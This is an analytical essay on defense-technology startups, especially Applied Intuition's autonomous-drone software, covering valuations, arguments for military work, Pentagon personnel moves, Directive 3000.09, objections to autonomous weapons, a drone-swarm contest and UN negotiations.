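These revenue figures are not strictly comparable. Applied Intuition's comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in the company's success, and Shield AI's is based on its own growth forecast for 2026. Even so, investors have valued all four companies at around 40 times revenue. Andreessen Horowitz says Applied Intuition's revenue has doubled every year recently. If it doubled again in 2025, a $30 billion offer would value the company at about the same multiple.

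Established contractors are far cheaper by this measure. The $100 billion valuation that Anduril discussed in July would put it in the same range as Lockheed Martin, whose annual sales exceed $70 billion, more than 30 times Anduril's. Anduril's price makes sense only if its investors expect many years of very fast growth.

### The case for military work

The argument that technology companies should work for the military has four premises:

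1. China and other rivals are building advanced weapons, and democracies must be strong enough to deter them.
2. Commercial companies now make the best software and employ the best software engineers.
3. Traditional defense contractors are too few and too slow to supply what is needed.
4. Companies that flourish in a democracy owe it some help with its defense.

The conclusion is that technology companies should build for the armed forces of democracies.

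Andreessen Horowitz calls its investments of this kind "American Dynamism". Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm, set out the idea in *Building American Dynamism* (2022). She applied the term to companies that serve the national interest, including housing, education and manufacturing companies as well as defense firms. The argument for military work is therefore part of a wider claim that startups can solve public problems.

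Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska put more weight on duty. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they argue that Silicon Valley developed in partnership with the government and its military research, then turned its talent to consumer products. They think its engineers have an obligation to help defend the country.

Anduril's *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022) focuses on the failings of the established contractors, describing them as weak at software and poorly rewarded for speed. After the company's 2026 funding round, its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said that the "most agile, adaptive, and ambitious companies" were best able to solve the problems facing the United States and its allies.

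There is good evidence that the Pentagon has few large contractors to choose from. According to a 2022 government review cited in Axios' *Tech race spurs U.S. investment in new defense suppliers*, the number of large aerospace and defense contractors that deal directly with the Pentagon fell from 51 to five in three decades, and the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three. These figures show a lack of competition, but not that new companies will deliver on time, especially once they have to build thousands of missiles or jets. Old and new companies are also less separate than the argument implies, since L3Harris, a large established contractor, invested in Shield AI in 2025.

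Without the duty premise, the other three show only that the military would benefit from commercial software, not that any particular company ought to supply it. Even with it, the conclusion is very general, so an engineer could accept all four premises and still refuse to work on a weapon that she thought unlawful or more likely to start a war than prevent one.

### Applied Intuition's version

Qasar Younis, Applied Intuition's chief executive, also speaks of duty. When the company bought EpiSci, he said that defense might be the most important industry it serves, and that it was "our responsibility as a company to field the best technology" for the United States and its allies. EpiSci's president, Dan Javorsek, made the usual deterrence argument, saying the goal was to avoid war by having a credible ability to punish aggression. Applied Intuition published both statements.

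The rest of the company's case is more commercial. Applied Intuition's *Bringing Vehicle Intelligence to Every Moving Machine* (2025) says that its civilian work brings speed to its military customers, and that its military work brings rigor and reliability to its civilian ones. Younis describes the company as known for its work with carmakers but "also deeply involved in defense". Unlike Karp and Zamiska, he does not ask engineers to turn away from trivial consumer products, and it would be hard for him to do so because his company sells software for in-car voice assistants and entertainment.

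Co-founder Peter Ludwig adds a safety argument: he hopes that soldiers will one day accomplish their missions without putting themselves in danger. This fits a company that also sells safer cars and trucks. But a safer car usually protects other people on the road as well as its passengers, whereas an uncrewed military vehicle protects the soldiers who would have been inside it and may be used to attack someone else.

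The premise about commercial software fits Applied Intuition's simulators, data tools and off-road driving software well. It fits the company's mission autonomy software less well, since civilian customers have little use for military tactics. Carmakers' money helped Applied Intuition afford to buy EpiSci, but carmakers did not develop EpiSci's dogfighting software.

Like Applied Intuition, Palantir has a large civilian business. Its revenue from US companies reached $984 million in the third quarter of 2026 and exceeded its revenue from the US government for the first time, according to Jadeja.

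### Investors and military demand

In *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that venture investors' habits are changing what militaries regard as normal and desirable. These investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to grow enormously, so they favor speed, scale and bold promises. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), written for Brown University's Costs of War project, the anthropologist Roberto González worries that startups and their backers will exaggerate what AI can do and push the Pentagon to adopt it before anyone has tested it properly.

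The amount of money involved makes the worry reasonable. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) puts investment in defense technology at $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025. Anduril's $5 billion round alone equals about a third of the 2026 figure. Investors who paid 40 times revenue need a much larger market, and Anduril and Shield AI sell mostly to governments. If the Pentagon decided it needed only a modest number of autonomous weapons, those investors would lose a great deal of money.

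One reply is that private money moves risk away from taxpayers. If the military does not want a product Anduril developed with its own money, Anduril's investors bear the loss. This is an advantage over contracts that cover a supplier's costs however long the work takes. But private funding also means that a company may have a finished weapon, and a strong motive to find a use for it, before the military has asked for one. Axios' article on new suppliers presents this as a strength, describing companies that build equipment before the military knows it needs it.

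The Pentagon can still refuse to buy what these companies make. The Army canceled its Robotic Combat Vehicle even though Applied Intuition, Anduril and Palantir had all worked on it. Much of the demand for cheap drones also comes from the war in Ukraine, where soldiers use many of them, rather than from investors' predictions.

Critics also argue that the industry overstates threats. American politicians and military officers did so in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. China's military growth is real, and democracies may suffer badly if they underestimate it. However, that growth alone does not determine how many autonomous weapons the United States should buy. Buying them could also lead China to buy more of its own, even if the United States intended them only to deter. Companies that sell the weapons are poor judges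 of how many are needed or how China would respond, so governments need advice from people who do not profit from the sales.

Applied Intuition is less exposed to the criticism about growth than Anduril or Shield AI. In the announcement of the 2025 round, BlackRock's Samir Menon attributed his firm's investment to autonomous driving and AI, not defense. The company's recent customers include Isuzu, Volkswagen, Honda and Nissan. It does not publish its military revenue, but its largest known military contract is worth up to $171.1 million. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over three years, Applied Intuition would receive about $57 million a year, roughly a seventh of its recurring revenue at the end of 2024. Other military contracts would raise that share, and growth in the car business would lower it.

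Applied Intuition wants influence as well as sales. It said that buying EpiSci would strengthen its role in "shaping U.S. defense policy". Its defense chief, Jason Brown, told Axios that "software and data are now, really, the weapons that matter most", and that it was shortsighted not to regard them as weapons. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells both. His remark makes it harder for Applied Intuition to present its military products as neutral tools.

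### Moves between companies and the Pentagon

Michael Brenes and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, warn in *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024) that investors could gain too much influence over military policy. They want Congress to supervise the industry more closely. Influence can come through lobbying, political connections, and people moving between companies and the government offices that deal with them.

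Mike Brown, for example, led the Defense Innovation Unit, which helped choose Applied Intuition for its first Army award, and later joined Shield Capital, a venture firm separate from Shield AI. He told Axios that the Pentagon should buy more small drones, commercial satellite data and AI software. He knows the subject well, but his firm invests in this kind of technology.

Anduril's political connections have raised similar questions. CNBC asked Schimpf in October 2026 about Palmer Luckey's ties to the Trump administration, shortly after Anduril announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. Schimpf answered, "We win based on the merits", according to Dina. A chief executive would say that whether or not it was true, so published test results and the reasons for each award would be better evidence.

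Colin Carroll has worked for both Applied Intuition and the Pentagon. Acquisition Talk's *In the fight* (2022), a podcast interview, introduces him as Applied Intuition's director of government relations. He had previously been chief operating officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had worked on Project Maven, the military's program for using AI to analyze drone video. In 2025 he returned to the Pentagon as chief of staff to Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense. Sportskeeda, an entertainment and sports site, cites his LinkedIn profile in reporting that he worked at Anduril between leaving Applied Intuition and returning to the Pentagon.

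A speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing said that the deputy secretary in many ways runs the department from day to day and drives its budget process. Feinberg wrote in the committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Stephen Feinberg* (2025) that he had spent 33 years building Cerberus, an investment firm that buys and reorganizes struggling companies.

Carroll did not stay long. Phillips (2025) reported in *Third top Pentagon aide Colin Carroll on administrative leave over leaks probe* that the Pentagon put him on leave in April 2025 during an investigation into leaks to the media. He later lost the job, and he disputes the accusation. No reports connected the investigation with Applied Intuition or Anduril.

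The dates give little support to the idea that Carroll steered money to Applied Intuition. The Pentagon's AI office awarded the company its $171.1 million contract in January 2025, before Feinberg took office, and chose its tools for Autonomy Factory more than a year after Carroll's removal. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where Carroll worked before joining Applied Intuition, did include the company in its agreement for AI testing tools, but only as one of 79 vendors.

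## Autonomous weapons criticism applied to Applied Intuition

Two of Applied Intuition's products, Acuity ISR/Strike and Drone Stack, can be used in attacks. (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.) How far the usual criticisms of autonomous weapons apply to them depends largely on whether a person must approve each strike, which is unclear from the company's announcements.

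### An attack by a team of drones

AeroVironment is best known for Switchblade, a drone that circles until it has a target and then flies into it. In July 2026 the company announced that Acuity ISR/Strike would run on its newer Mayhem 10, one of the small expendable drones that the Army calls "launched effects". A Mayhem 10 carries a 10-pound payload, which can be a camera, a jammer, a radio relay or a warhead. It can fly more than 100 kilometers and stay in the air for over 50 minutes. According to AeroVironment's *AV and Applied Intuition Establish Strategic Collaboration to Advance Uncrewed Teaming* (2026), teams of these drones under one operator's supervision will "autonomously find, fix, track, target, and engage targets".

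Those five verbs come from US targeting doctrine, which adds a sixth step, assessing the result.

| Step | Meaning in US doctrine | What the companies say | What they don't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target | The software detects targets autonomously | What it can recognize, and how often it is wrong |
| Fix | Establish what the target is and where | The drones share targeting data in real time | Whether a person confirms the identification |
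| Track | Keep following it | The drones coordinate and adjust to threats | What they do if civilians come close |
| Target | Choose a weapon and get approval to attack | The drones do this autonomously | Who gives the approval, and whether it covers one target or many |
| Engage | Attack | The drones do this autonomously | Whether the operator can still call off the attack |

The operator's announced role at every step is supervision, but "operator oversight", the phrase both companies use, could describe several arrangements. If an operator sends six drones to look for rocket launchers along a road, and one detects a vehicle that the software classifies as a launcher, she might have to approve an attack on that vehicle. She might instead have given approval before takeoff to attack any launcher along the road, or she might only watch the screen and have a few seconds to object.

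The companies have flown several Mayhem 10s together in a demonstration. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AV, Applied Intuition Team to Bring Collaborative Autonomy to Mayhem 10* reports that the drones swarmed and adapted to simulated threats, something the companies had not yet tested in April. The demonstration is evidence that the drones can coordinate, but not that they can tell a launcher from a fuel truck. According to DefenseScoop's *AV and Applied Intuition team up to bring collaborative autonomy*, the companies did not disclose when or where the demonstration took place, and an Applied Intuition spokesperson declined to say whether the work was part of an existing Army contract.

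Human approval is hardest to guarantee when a drone loses its radio link. Applied Intuition says its software flew AEVEX's Atlas drones in an Army demonstration at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, and that such drones can "detect, identify and strike high-value targets" even when communications and navigation are disrupted. Several aircraft flew at once, and the software took control and then worked with soldiers to carry out missions. The company does not say whether any aircraft attacked a target while out of contact.

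Applied Intuition's description covers two cases. In the first, a soldier picks out a launcher on the screen and the drone loses contact during its approach, but it can still finish the attack that the soldier chose. In the second, the drone loses contact before it has found anything and attacks anyway, so the software has chosen the target.

Applied Intuition also advertises Drone Stack as capable of "precision engagement under defined rules of engagement". Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. Software can enforce some of them well, such as a map boundary, a time limit or a list of permitted vehicle types. It is much harder to write code to determine whether a driver has hostile intent, or whether an attack would harm too many civilians for its military value. The company does not say who defines the rules, or whether a person applies them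 at the moment of attack.

### The US rule

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and in 2026 President Trump ordered another update by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That update may have changed some of the 2023 requirements.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the directive's categories:

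- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also do this, but a person watches it and can intervene.

Acuity ISR/Strike on a Mayhem 10 could fall into any of these categories, depending on its settings and orders. Marketing does not reliably show which one applies. Anduril has advertised its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", which suggests that the operator only supervises. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, so the military was reportedly using a possibly autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Applied Intuition's customers may do the same, but they could later change how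 they use the drone without buying a new one.

The phrase "specific groups of targets" is also ambiguous. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. A Mayhem 10 on a long flight could easily face this problem, and the person who approved the attack would not have seen the tanks in their new positions.

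The directive requires every weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not steer the weapon or approve each shot, but the people who authorize and operate it must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. How much judgment is appropriate depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the standard vague for this reason. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticizes the 2023 revision for replacing "shall" with "will" in this rule, since "shall" signals a legal obligation. A Pentagon official said the change merely followed the department's style guide.

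The directive requires senior officials to review weapons that combine a high degree of autonomy with the potential to kill. It does not ban any kind of weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) when the revision came out. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review, which gives the armed services a reason to keep a person selecting the targets, or at least to say that a person does. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

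A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If that means a person approves every attack, the statement goes further than the directive's 2023 text, which allows weapons that select their own targets. Just Security did not find any reports that the US military had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, or any direct Pentagon statement that it had not.

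Congress may not make the rule much clearer. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions in June that emphasize human responsibility but largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate's bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, like the directive, does not define those levels.

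### The objections and the replies

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. These groups object to a type of weapon, so their arguments apply to Applied Intuition only to the extent that its products have the features they oppose.

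One objection is that nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The operator may not have foreseen the attack, the programmer may have written the software years earlier for another purpose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The Pentagon replies that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a reasonable legal answer when a commander knows roughly what the weapon will do, but it is less convincing when one person supervises a whole team of Mayhem 10s, because she may be responsible for decisions she had no time to examine. Armies also need procedures that set out who checks what. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers draft procedures for AI targeting because official doctrine does not yet include any.

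The objection therefore applies to Applied Intuition's software if the operator only supervises. Having the operator approve each strike would mostly answer it, provided they had enough time and information to refuse. The division of work between companies strengthens the objection, since a mistaken attack by a Mayhem 10 could be caused by Applied Intuition's software, AeroVironment's sensor or the operator's instructions.

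Critics also doubt that machines can reliably tell civilians from fighters. The law protects fighters who are surrendering or badly wounded, but a camera may not show their condition or intent. Supporters such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin reply that soldiers make terrible mistakes when frightened, tired or angry, and that machines might eventually follow the law more consistently. Arkin may be right for some tasks. A warship at sea is far easier to identify than a fighter in a town, and a machine that attacks only warships raises much less concern than one that attacks people.

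A recognition system that is accurate by ordinary standards can still be dangerous where most of the objects it scans are civilian. Suppose an area contains 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, and the software correctly flags 95 percent of the military trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones. It will flag about 10 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so about two out of three flagged trucks will be civilian. These numbers are invented, but they show why a claim of "precision" means little without error rates for a particular place and type of target. Neither the Mayhem 10 release nor the Drone Stack post gives error rates or specifies whether the software is meant to recognize people as well as vehicles. The objection is therefore serious for both products, though it doesn't prove that they perform badly.

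A third complaint would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and so should not decide to end one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Supporters answer that people killed by artillery or landmines get no individual consideration either, and that humans still decide to fight the war and launch the weapon. This reply shows that older weapons can be impersonal too, but not that this is acceptable. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars without an operator in the early 1990s. Applied Intuition's products are open to this complaint if they select targets without human approval, especially if the targets are people. Having an operator approve a long list of targets in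 a few seconds would do little to answer it.

The last major objection is that these weapons make war more likely. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to attack, and opposing machines could escalate a clash before anyone understood what was happening. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so "easier for you to go to war". Supporters reply that such weapons deter attacks, and at least one rival seems to have one already. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

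This objection applies to Applied Intuition regardless of how its customers approve strikes. Having a person approve each one would slow a fast exchange between machines, but cheap drones would still put fewer soldiers at risk. While other companies sell similar software, one supplier probably adds little to the danger behind this objection, and its refusal to sell would change little. That is a reason for governments to agree on limits.

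### Testing and faster deployment

Applied Intuition can also defend itself by citing its experience with testing software, its original business, which most weapons makers cannot do as easily. Simulation is good at exposing failures that engineers can describe and reproduce, such as a delayed radio message or two drones choosing the same target. It is less useful for situations they failed to imagine, such as a new decoy or families sheltering beside a parked military truck. A simulator can measure whether a drone hit the vehicle it aimed at, but a person still has to decide whether attacking that vehicle would have been lawful.

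Critics can answer that better testing also puts more weapons into use sooner. Applied Intuition has described its work in similar terms. When the Pentagon chose Applied Intuition's development platform, the company said its defense business "accelerates the deployment" of autonomous capabilities, and Jason Brown welcomed a part in their "testing and fielding". Test results can also help a weapon pass official review. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders had regarded the directive's review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

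Both claims can be true, because a weapon can become safer per attack and still cause more harm in total. If testing cuts the rate of mistaken attacks from one in 100 to one in 200, but the military then makes 1,000 attacks instead of 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from one to five. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the military would otherwise have done. A well-tested drone might replace artillery that would have killed more civilians, or the military might use it for attacks that nobody would have ordered before. Applied Intuition's testing tools are a good reason to expect fewer software faults, but they do not resolve the objections about responsibility or escalation.

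### The Pentagon's drone swarm contest

A Pentagon contest in 2026 showed the limits some AI companies set on military work. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicles. Companies had to complete each stage before entering the next. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later stages covered finding targets and eventually attacking them.

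OpenAI joined through partners, including Applied Intuition, according to The Decoder. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targeting. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the whole project.

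OpenAI's limit applies only to its own technology and does not stop Applied Intuition from supplying the parts that OpenAI avoids. Translating commands can also affect an attack. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped run the contest, wanted commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. If a commander says "don't fire near the bridge" and the translation loses the word "don't", people could die even though OpenAI's model never chose a target. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted to act faster, which could make that harder.

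Google withdrew completely from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company told the government on February 11 that it would not continue, although its submission had been successful. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg saw. The withdrawal shows that a company could leave after being chosen, but it is little evidence of whether the software the remaining companies were building was safe.

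The Pentagon had planned a six-month contest. On November 19, ten months after the launch, it said it would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement did not name any competitors, so it does not show how far Applied Intuition got.

### The Minab school strike

Early in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to NOTUS, US forces had labeled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says press reports citing US officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir's Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Palantir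 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

This strike is poor evidence about Acuity ISR/Strike, though critics of military AI have good reason to cite it. Maven draws on large collections of data, often long before a weapon is launched, while Acuity ISR/Strike detects targets with the drone's own sensors. An old database entry can cause a school to be listed as a military target in Maven, whereas a drone is more likely to misidentify something in its camera footage. For the same reason, a finding that cleared Maven would not show that Applied Intuition's software was safe.

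The two kinds of software could still fail together. If a commander sent Mayhem 10s to a location taken from outdated records, the drones might detect children in the yard and call off the attack, or they might attack the building as instructed. Critics would learn more from a test of Applied Intuition's software in this situation than they can from the Minab investigation. Acuity's decision aid for commanders is closer to Maven, but it would need its own tests.

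### The UN talks

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

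The agreement does not yet limit Applied Intuition, but the eventual rules could, depending on their wording. A rule requiring a person to select every target would still allow a Mayhem 10 to finish an approved attack after losing its radio link, but not to find and attack a new target. A ban on autonomous attacks against people, as the Red Cross recommends, might still allow the software to attack radars and unoccupied vehicles. If governments instead copied the American phrase about appropriate human judgment, Applied Intuition might not have to change its software.
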